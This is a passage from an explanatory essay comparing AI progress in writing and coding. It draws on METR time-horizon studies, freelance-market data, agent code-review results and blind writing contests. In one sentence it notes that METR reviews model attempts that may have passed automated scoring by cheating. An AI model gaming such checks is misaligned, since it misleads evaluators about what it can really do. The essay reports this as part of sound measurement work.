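Lambert says companies have no market incentive to fix any of this, because "all the money in AI is elsewhere". His main example is GPT-4.5. OpenAI promoted it as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, and people liked its prose. In August, Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), a newsletter review of new models, reported that OpenAI was retiring it as GPT-5 came out. Lambert says this was because GPT-4.5 was too slow and cost too much to run.

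The episode suggests that OpenAI would not keep running an expensive model for its prose, but it doesn't show that good prose is cheap to produce. Lambert describes GPT-4.5 as a big model that, by all reports, had only light post-training. If it wrote well because of its size, better writing may raise the cost of every answer, and a little more attention to writing during training would not be enough.

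Users praised the creative writing of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Lambert suspects that the team took care over its data or training. But he says no company is close to giving up any ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose.

It isn't obvious that a company has to sacrifice writing to improve coding. Altman blamed OpenAI's limited capacity, not a conflict between the two skills, and said that even models built for coding should write well. He also hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would be much better at writing than GPT-4.5. Yet Lambert, writing in Interconnects about the textbook he had used GPT-5.5 Pro to proofread, still named GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2 among the models best known for their writing. Either OpenAI's priorities hadn't changed much, or the problem was harder to fix than Altman had implied.

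### Models built to write

If neglect is the main problem, a developer that concentrates on prose should do well. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with the model that wrote the story about Mila and Kai. OpenAI singled the model out for its creative writing, but it still had the usual habits of AI prose. An article quoted in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* identifies it as an early version of GPT-5 and lists some words it often used, including "hum", "echo" and "liminal". When asked for a story about a party, the model described "the soft hum of distant conversation".

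Smaller companies have gone further. Sudowrite, which sells software to fiction writers, trained a model called Muse on literary texts it had permission to use. Muse has no content filters, can imitate samples of a customer's prose, and has a creativity setting that runs from one to eleven. AI Central's *Creativity Demands Specialization* says reviewers consistently find that it avoids the stock phrases of general models and handles pacing and subtext well. That is promising, but reviews by people who know which model they are using are weaker evidence than blind tests. The same article reports that the publisher Castalia House is crowdfunding another fiction model.

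In August 2026, a tester for Every tried a writing model from a new lab that blames the sameness of AI prose on training. The tester concluded in *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) that the lab had made the prose less predictable, "but not necessarily any better". This is one person's test, but it suggests that mode collapse isn't the whole problem. A developer can add variety by making a model choose less likely words, but many unlikely words are bad choices.

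The strongest evidence for this view still comes from the models trained on a single author's books, but those models were copying an existing voice, and a general writing model would have to develop its own.

### Neglected or difficult?

By 2026 Lambert had come to doubt that neglect alone explained the lag. "I do not think writing is just ignored," he wrote after finishing the textbook. He thought writing was hard and that developers lacked good data for improving it. In the earlier essay he had said that a great AI writer would need an entirely new post-training process. He thought a company could afford this, but did not expect the result to come close to the best human writers within a few years.

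Training data for writing can be scarce even though the world is full of good books, because a finished book doesn't include the request that prompted it, the outline or the discarded drafts. Programmers, by contrast, often publish a project's whole history, change by change, along with its tests. A model can learn from this history how to get from a request to a working result.

Developers could make up some of the shortage if they wanted to. They could pay writers to record their drafts, or have a model summarise good books into outlines and then train it to write the books from the outlines. They could also hire better judges, which is why Sun thinks the difficulty of evaluating prose may be the easiest obstacle to remove. Sun cites a 14-question rubric for short stories that the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty drew up with literary agents, professors and writing students. One question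 is whether a story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Sun reports that experts who used the rubric largely agreed with each other, even on originality. Expert judgment therefore looks consistent enough to train on, though this doesn't show that a model trained on it would write good stories.

If writing lags mainly because developers have neglected it, a modest amount of training aimed at prose should make an existing model write much better. If it lags because the quality of prose is hard to check, the same training should bring only small gains until someone develops a better way to judge it.

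A developer could test this view fairly by taking one base model, spending a small part of the post-training budget on prose, and asking readers to compare the result blind with the ordinary version and with professional work. The pieces would have to be long enough for structure to matter, and readers should see many by the same model, because they can't spot repeated openings from a single story. So far, training on one author's books has sharply improved short passages, but no general writing model has clearly shown a similar improvement.

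If such a jump came, slow progress in writing would be a poor reason to expect slow progress in law or medicine, where better models could earn far more. Forecasters would learn more from what the companies are paying people to work on. The fields most likely to stay behind would be those with little money in them and those where experts value something a company doesn't want in its assistant, such as a strong opinion.

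## The view that markets make progress in coding easier to see

Both explanations so far assume that models really have improved less at writing than at coding. On the market view, they may not have, and the apparent gap is due to what buyers will accept.

The argument starts from the claim that average code is useful and average writing is not. Robinson, in *What is AI good at?*, says average code only has to follow conventions, handle the common cases and get a job done, but "average writing is usually the writing we skip". The blog post *Where are all the banger blog posts?* suggests that this is because people who use a program see only what it does, whereas a reader sees every word. A website can be a pleasure to use even if its code is clumsy, but clumsy sentences spoil an essay.

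The next premise is that models have improved about as much at writing as at coding. Neither blog post claims this, and Robinson thinks AI is better at coding partly because it can test its code. But if the premise is true, equal gains in quality will make programs useful well before they make essays worth reading. People can see whether work gets used more easily than they can see how close rejected work came to being good enough.

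### How a threshold hides progress

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the quality of an AI's work varies from one attempt to the next along a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A buyer uses anything above an acceptance threshold *T* and throws the rest away. The share of the work that buyers accept is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m-T}{s}\right)$$

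where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table applies this to three kinds of work, with thresholds invented for illustration. Each row adds one standard deviation to the average quality of all three.

| Gain in average quality | Product descriptions (threshold 2 below the old mean) | Code for a web page (threshold at the old mean) | Novels (threshold 3 above the old mean) |
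|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 99.9% | 84% | 2.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | Over 99.9% | 97.7% | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

After the first gain, buyers accept 34 more web pages in every hundred, but only about two more novels. The share of acceptable novels has risen 17-fold, but few people would notice while 98 in every hundred still fail. After the third gain, buyers accept 34 more novels in every hundred, which would look to the public like a sudden breakthrough even though the model had been improving at a steady rate.

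Progress is also hard to see in the product descriptions, because nearly all of them were good enough to begin with. A model could therefore get steadily better at every kind of writing without appearing to improve, because its routine copy had already passed that threshold and its fiction was still far below it.

Real thresholds can also change over time. A shop's booking page only has to work, even if better ones exist elsewhere, but a new novel competes with every other book the reader could pick up. The threshold for fiction therefore rises as the supply of good fiction grows, and machine-written novels might stay below it for much longer than the table suggests. The figures for novels are also sensitive to the exact shape of the curve's far tail.

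If something like this model is right, a forecaster should judge a field's progress by having experts grade the AI work that buyers reject, rather than by how much people use AI in the field. If the rejected work is getting better quickly, the field may change soon.

### Tolerating flaws and finding them

Code's error tolerance, or how little a flaw lowers its value to the user, is easy to confuse with how easily someone can find the flaw. Tests help people find flaws, but they can also make buyers seem more tolerant of flaws than they are.

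Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing a program that works. If it makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Tests pick out the working program, so the buyer never has to look at the failures. A buyer of prose with the same 30% chance has to read 3.3 drafts on average to find a good one. For the novels in the second row of the table, the average is 44 manuscripts, or about 350 hours of reading at eight hours each. If a perfect automatic check for novels existed, the model could write a hundred and have a 90% chance of producing at least one acceptable novel.

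These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A model that has misunderstood the request will probably fail five times for the same reason.

An imperfect check is much less useful when good work is rare. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. If half the drafts are good, 80% of those it passes are good. If only 2.3% are good, as with the novels, about 9% of those it passes are good, so the buyer still has to read many drafts to find a good one.

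Verifiability therefore explains some of coding's apparent advantage in the market. Buyers seem willing to accept a coding model that often fails because tests let them discard the failures easily. Code loses this advantage when its flaws are hard to find. A program with a security hole can pass every test and run for years before an attacker finds the hole, and the damage may cost more than the program was worth. Ordinary bugs can be hard to find too. Red Hat's *Why faster coding isn't making delivery any faster* describes developers trying to work out which harmless-looking edit in a 2,000-line change broke something.

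Buyers in both fields also pay people to fix flawed AI work. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, clients on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, hire people to turn AI-generated code into production websites and to improve machine translations.

Gains in coding may be less visible than the argument implies, because much of the extra code never becomes a new product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools, up to and including agents that work on their own, raised the number of changes developers made by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. Some of the extra code may not have been good enough, but other work, such as review or deciding what to build, may also have held developers up.

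### Readers do buy average prose

Average prose is plainly useful for some purposes. A slightly awkward product description can still sell the product. Robinson, too, makes exceptions to the claim that average prose is useless. They are release notes, summaries and routine emails, where readers want known information and originality can get in the way.

Books are a harder test, because readers choose them and usually pay for them. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that average quality, measured by sales ranks and readers' ratings, fell as releases grew. But the number of books with a modest readership rose, and readers gained a little overall.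 This is roughly what the threshold model predicts when a large increase in new work is mostly poor but includes a few pieces that people want.

Some books containing AI-generated text sell well. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Novels in which the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, but their share of sales grew over time, and they took some of the top ranks from books with no detected AI text.

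These sales count against the idea that a nearly good novel is worth almost nothing, at least in genre fiction. They don't show that models can write good novels unaided, because a person may have written up to three-quarters of a book in this group and edited the rest. Among the best sellers, books with substantial AI text also used more distinctive language from existing books than those without it, and the overlap rose with revenue, so some of what readers liked may have come from other authors.

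### Which freelancers lost work first

Freelance marketplaces give some indication of when buyers start to find a machine's work good enough, because a client who can do a job with ChatGPT may never advertise it. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, writers lost work before programmers did. The order should have been the reverse if buyers generally had a higher threshold for writing than for code.

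In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) tracked freelancers on one platform from May 2022 to October 2023, using construction designers as the comparison group. After ChatGPT's release, translators completed about 9% fewer jobs than the comparison implied and business writers about 8% fewer, while web developers completed 6.4% more.

Qiao and colleagues explain the difference with a model of competition between freelancers. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of a job. This cuts a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, but it also shrinks the market, *S*(*a*), because some clients stop hiring. If *n* identical freelancers compete, each one does

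$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

jobs, where *b* measures how far the price falls as freelancers offer more work. When AI improves slightly, the top of the fraction changes at the rate *c* + *S*′(*a*), where *S*′(*a*) is negative because demand is shrinking. Freelancers gain as long as the cost saving is larger than the lost demand. The model assumes that the loss of demand speeds up as AI improves, so there is one inflection point, after which every improvement hurts them.

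Qiao and colleagues tested this by treating the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement. As the model predicts, some of the 13 kinds of work went from gaining to losing, but none went from losing to gaining. By this account, AI had already passed the inflection point for translation and business writing when ChatGPT came out, but not for web development.

Other studies of the period also found that writing work declined more than coding work, but they found a decline for programmers rather than a gain. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that advertisements for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months, compared with those for jobs that needed manual skills. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) breaks this decline down by field, giving 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. The findings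 on programmers may differ partly because one team counted advertisements and the other counted the jobs that individual freelancers completed.

Routine coding has since declined too. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that advertisements for content writing fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall between early 2023 and early 2025. In the following year, web development's share of all advertisements fell the most, by 1.98 percentage points, compared with 0.57 points for content writing. This comparison understates the decline in writing, because 0.57 points was almost a third of content writing's remaining share. Some coding work grew, with mobile development gaining 2.27 points.

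Other figures also show large falls in both writing and coding work. The data firm Vollna counted 32% fewer writing projects on Upwork in 2025 and 27% fewer in IT and networking, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). On the Ukrainian platform Freelancehunt, copywriting projects fell by 69% in a year, HTML and CSS jobs by 70% and web programming by 60%, according to Finance.ua's *Українські фрилансери втрачають замовлення*. The war accounts for some of the fall on Freelancehunt, since Ukrainian clients cut back more than foreign ones.

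These studies suggest that AI became good enough for much routine writing around 2022 and for much routine web coding two or three years later. This supports the idea that thresholds matter but contradicts the idea that the threshold is always higher for prose. It may also help explain why coding has seemed to advance so quickly since then. AI was crossing the threshold for routine coding, where each improvement changes what buyers do, while it was already good enough for some writing and still far from good enough for the rest.

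The type of task seems to matter as much as the field. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that freelance work declined for "About us" pages, proofreading and JavaScript web design, but grew for creative writing, chatbots and machine learning. Short jobs and jobs for inexperienced freelancers declined most.

Hiring data also suggests that buyers care less about quality above the threshold. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. In the categories most exposed to AI, signs of skill such as education, experience and past ratings became about 7.8% less important in predicting whom clients hired, while price became slightly more important. The threshold model can explain this. Suppose one freelancer's average work is at the threshold and another's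 is one standard deviation above it. Clients would accept 50% of the first one's work and 84% of the second one's. If AI raises both averages by 1.5 standard deviations, the figures become 93% and 99%, so clients have little reason to pay more for the better freelancer.

Some figures fit less well. If AI takes over the least demanding work first, cheap jobs should disappear fastest. That happened on Freelancehunt, where the number of paid projects under 2,000 hryvnias fell by almost 45% in a year, while the number over 7,000 fell by only 5%. But GigRadar's *Upwork market data for Q2 2026* (2026) found that jobs worth more than $5,000 fell most steeply that quarter, by 18.8%, compared with 14.2% for all jobs. A single quarter may be unusual, and an expensive job can be a large amount of easy work.

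Freelance data also can't show that a machine writes as well as the person it replaced. A client who would have paid $200 for good copy may settle for mediocre copy that costs almost nothing. A drop in job advertisements therefore shows only that clients found the machine's work good enough for the price.

### When readers know that a machine wrote it

AI-written prose might have another disadvantage in the market if readers value it less because a machine wrote it. Users of a program rarely ask who wrote it, but readers do, and some object to AI writing on principle. Wang (2026) observes in *Why Is AI Bad at Writing?* that "Being AI is sufficient to hate it" for many critics.

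Experiments have found that disclosing AI's involvement lowers readers' ratings of creative writing only slightly. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that telling readers AI had helped to produce a text made no meaningful difference to their ratings. The same researchers later ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and concluded in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people consistently rate creative writing lower when they believe AI wrote it or helped, largely because it seems less authentic. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, gives the average drop as 6.2%.

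Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to Claude. They showed 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude, and credited it to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. Readers guessed that the supposed human had spent 148 minutes on the story and Claude six. Those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, whoever was credited, yet average ratings did not differ reliably between labels. The study was too small to rule out a modest penalty, however. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be about 0.29 points, not far from the observed difference of 0.20 points.

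A penalty of 0.29 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation in these ratings. In the threshold model, it would reduce acceptance from 50% to 42% when the threshold is at the mean. When the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, it would cut acceptance roughly in half, from 0.13% to 0.07%, so the penalty could matter most for the most ambitious writing. But a constant penalty would make readers rate machine prose lower without slowing its improvement. To hide years of progress, the penalty would have to keep growing. It also disappears in blind tests, so it can't explain poor results in them.

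A selection effect could hide progress in AI writing. If people recognise machine prose mainly when it is bad, they will judge all of it by its failures. Suppose a model writes 100 articles, 40 of them bad, and readers recognise 80% of the bad ones as AI but only 10% of the good ones. They will notice 32 bad articles and 6 good ones, and conclude that 84% of AI writing is bad. If a better model writes only 20 bad articles out of 100, readers will notice 16 bad ones and 8 good ones. The share of bad articles has halved, but readers' estimate has fallen only from 84% to 67%.

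Book reviews give some support to this. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, and some used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia didn't establish which books AI had actually written, so the analysis shows that readers associate AI with bad prose, but it doesn't show how much good AI prose they fail to notice.

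Writers who use AI well may also leave no trace of it. Wang used to have Claude write first drafts but rewrote them so thoroughly that detection software never flagged the result. However, Wang says the drafts never came close to being good enough, and eventually stopped asking for them. Selection can't explain Wang's judgment, or Lambert's similar experience with the textbook, because both writers saw everything the model produced.

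### What would refute the view

Counting acceptable novels would be a poor test of progress in writing. If the share of a model's novels that were acceptable rose from 0.13% to 2.3%, a panel that read 300 manuscripts before the rise and 300 after it would expect to find none or one acceptable the first time and about seven the second. Researchers could learn more by asking the panel to apply several standards, including low ones that many manuscripts would meet.

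Comparing old and new models directly would avoid the threshold. If average quality has risen by one standard deviation, a random draft from the newer model should beat a random draft from the older one 76% of the time (Φ(1/√2)), even if neither is fit to publish. Researchers could ask experienced programmers and editors to choose the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, one from each model, and then compare the win rates. If the newer model won 76% of the coding comparisons but only 55% of the writing comparisons, the gain would be one standard deviation in coding and about 0.18 in writing. A gap like that, repeated across several generations of models, would refute the claim that the two skills are improving equally.

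Disagreement between judges pulls win rates towards 50% and is probably greater for prose than for code, so the researchers would have to allow for it. They could estimate it by showing the same pairs to several editors.

Users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than GPT-4.5's, which is evidence against equal progress in coding and writing, at least between those two models. But they knew which model they were using, so a blind comparison would be a fairer test.

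## How models compare with professional programmers

METR has compared models with skilled programmers since March 2025, when Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best models then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models had reached 27 hours. What this steep rise means for professional programming depends on how METR chooses its tasks and defines success.

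### Timing people, then models

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, and the ordinary average is two and a half.

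Next, a model attempts each task six times, using a program that lets it run commands and see the results. An automatic check scores each attempt, and reviewers look at any attempt that may have succeeded by cheating. METR then estimates the model's time horizon from the scores.

The time horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

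A model with a two-hour time horizon can also have a much better or worse than even chance at a particular two-hour task. When GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Asking it to try again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

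### How fast the time horizon has grown

METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. An early version of GPT-4 now had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour, GPT-5 just over three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at METR's first estimate.

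The measured rate of improvement depends partly on which tasks METR uses. Switching to the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Both sets show exponential growth.

The estimates are least certain for the best models. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over 12. The test set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its chance of success drops to one half. Harder tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually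 running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

For the November report, METR added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers. The increase from one hour to 27 in the 20 months since March 2025 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's current estimate, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

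Kinniment and colleagues also compared the models' results with those of the skilled people METR tested, and on coding and optimisation tasks the models usually matched or beat them. This direct comparison is easier to interpret than a time horizon, because people fail long tasks too. If half of the professionals who start a 27-hour task never finish it, a model that succeeds half the time does as well as they do.

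The models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. They designed evaluations that METR's staff couldn't use, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

On self-contained tasks of up to roughly a day, the best models of late 2026 are about as good as the professionals METR hired, and often better. This holds when somebody has specified the task clearly and written a program to score it.

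### What the chart can't show

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which Witkin supports with METR's own published list of how they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which excludes work that requires judgement about what a good result would be. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to economise on a scarce resource. Few tasks carry a severe penalty for mistakes, whereas a programmer at work can't start again after deleting a customer's records.

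Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR's description of the people it pays partly supports this, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also start each task without knowing the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long, because somebody who works on the code every day would be faster. Counting only successful attempts could make the times too short, since the people who would have taken longest may have given up.

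Errors of this kind affect the estimated time horizons more than the estimate of how fast they grow. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would be too, but the horizons would double just as often. The trend is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice the true figure for 16-hour tasks. A measured rise from one hour to 16 would really be a rise from one hour to eight, or three doublings instead of four. The true doubling time would be a third longer than METR's estimate, and progress would still be rapid. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also suggests that noise in the human times is not producing the trend.

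The criticism that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa wrote a note for METR responding to misinterpretations of the time horizon and explaining its limitations. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and says an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's day of work. This is a fair defence against people who misread the chart, but METR also concedes much of Witkin's criticism of using it to forecast the automation of jobs.

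Evidence from real work is more useful here than evidence from tests. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon on real work. The estimate assumes a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, on the longer ones, so doubling the length of a task divided the odds by about 1.6. If METR's formula holds, the odds would be even at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the time horizon would have doubled roughly every five months.

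This estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each date, and OpenAI's idea of a two-hour task may not match METR's. But it suggests that Witkin is right about the level and METR is broadly right about the direction. The time horizon on OpenAI's work is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured, yet it is growing fast. Naam is more pessimistic about the rate, finding that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. Even on the five-month estimate, the ratio of METR's figure to the one for real work would double in about a year.

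### Code that works but isn't ready to use

Part of the difference comes from what counts as finished. On a shared software project, a programmer proposes a change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. They want to know whether the change works, but they also have to maintain it afterwards.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. A programmer had already written a solution and tests for each task. The agent worked without seeing the tests, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

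The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand. None was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
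| Other problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests made little difference to the other faults, although four changes are too few to say much. Each fault might be easy to fix, but all 15 changes had at least three. The researchers guessed that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. That is about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

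One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text without splitting an emoji or an accented letter in half. The maintainer's version used the project's existing function for counting such characters. The agent wrote a new helper that listed every point where the string could be cut, and added three input checks that the maintainer had left out. If both versions return the right text, both would pass a test that compares only their outputs, but a maintainer would still care about having an extra helper to maintain.

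Documentation is a kind of writing, and METR gives it as an example of something that is hard to score automatically because it is in ordinary language. So some of what professional programmers do, and some of what the agent did badly, counts as writing rather than coding. A model could become very good at passing tests and still write explanations that programmers can't use.

The results probably understate how useful the agent would be on other projects. Both projects in the study were mature, with hundreds of contributors and very high standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. A small company's internal tool may need far less documentation. The researchers also saw the agent make decent partial progress on the qualities that tests miss. They thought it might be improving at these as fast as at getting the function right, though from a lower level.

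*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites a similar finding from other METR work, that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used test based on real problems in open-source projects.

Newer models are much better at writing code that maintainers would accept. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 the following month, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared.

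The true rise over these 15 months may be smaller than the measured one, from 0% to 49%. None of the 15 earlier changes was good enough, but a model with a true success rate of 18% would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in 20. The tasks and graders also differed. Still, the gap is large enough that models have probably improved, and at more than passing tests. The best model now writes mergeable code about half the time on a demanding benchmark. A professional programmer whose colleagues rejected half of their changes would be weak, although a model can produce changes much faster.

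### Whether programmers get more done

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save programmers time, which they might do even if their code is flawed. Experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

The faults in the agent's code help to explain the result, as METR's researchers suggested, because the 18 tasks came from two of the projects in the trial. A typical task took a maintainer 78 minutes by hand. If the agent's version needs 42 minutes of repairs, the developer saves time only when writing the instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code take less than 36 minutes in total. The developers in the trial knew their projects well, which made them hard to speed up. The agent might help more on unfamiliar code, where a developer would need longer than 78 minutes to do the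 task alone.

The trial is now out of date, and repeating it has become difficult because it requires developers to do some of their work without AI, which many no longer want to do. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In a separate question, the median was 40% of their team's staff. These answers are opinions about the agents' value, not measurements of their effect, but people who value the agents this highly are unlikely to volunteer to work without them.

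Their reluctance would also distort the results of any trial that went ahead. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, for fear of having to do them without AI, the trial will show no effect. Developers who refuse to take part also cause the trial to underestimate AI's effect, because those who remain gain least from AI.

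Researchers can avoid this by letting everyone use AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gives a language model extra training. The people with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

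That is a large gain between generations of models, and it measures what people and models achieve together. It can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, though, because everyone in the pilot used AI. The pilot also covered only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success, the program's running time. A speed-up on such a task may be larger than on a programmer's usual mix of work.

### From code to finished software

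When developers code faster, the number of finished products grows by less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that a 180% rise in developers' code changes brought only a 50% rise in projects.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if all the extra code were good. Suppose writing code takes up a share *s* of the work on a product, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast without affecting the rest. The output of finished products is then multiplied by

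$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

A 180% increase in changes corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. If writing code is half the work, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2.8), or 1.47, which is close to the 50% increase in the study. A modest rise in finished software is therefore compatible with a very large improvement in coding, though the match doesn't prove that the other half of the work is what limits output. Developers may be splitting their work into smaller changes, or spending the extra effort on existing projects.

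The other half of the work includes deciding what to build, talking to users, reviewing code and keeping the product running. Models do only some of this well. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and concludes that people remain central to its research.

Epoch AI found something similar in its own work, which is research rather than software for sale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

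Models are therefore much further from replacing professionals at building finished products than at checkable tasks. They make the people who build software more productive, but by less than benchmarks suggest. If coding is half the work, even instant, perfect code would only double the output of finished software, and any further gain would require AI that can do the other half.

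## How models compare with professional writers

The nearest equivalent to METR's timed tasks for prose is a direct comparison between models and human writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon gave 28 trained writers and three AI models the same assignments, then asked readers to choose between the results without telling them which were written by AI.

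### The contest

All but one of the writers had finished or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Each assignment was to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in at most 450 words. The writers chose which authors to imitate, earned $75 per passage and had no deadline.

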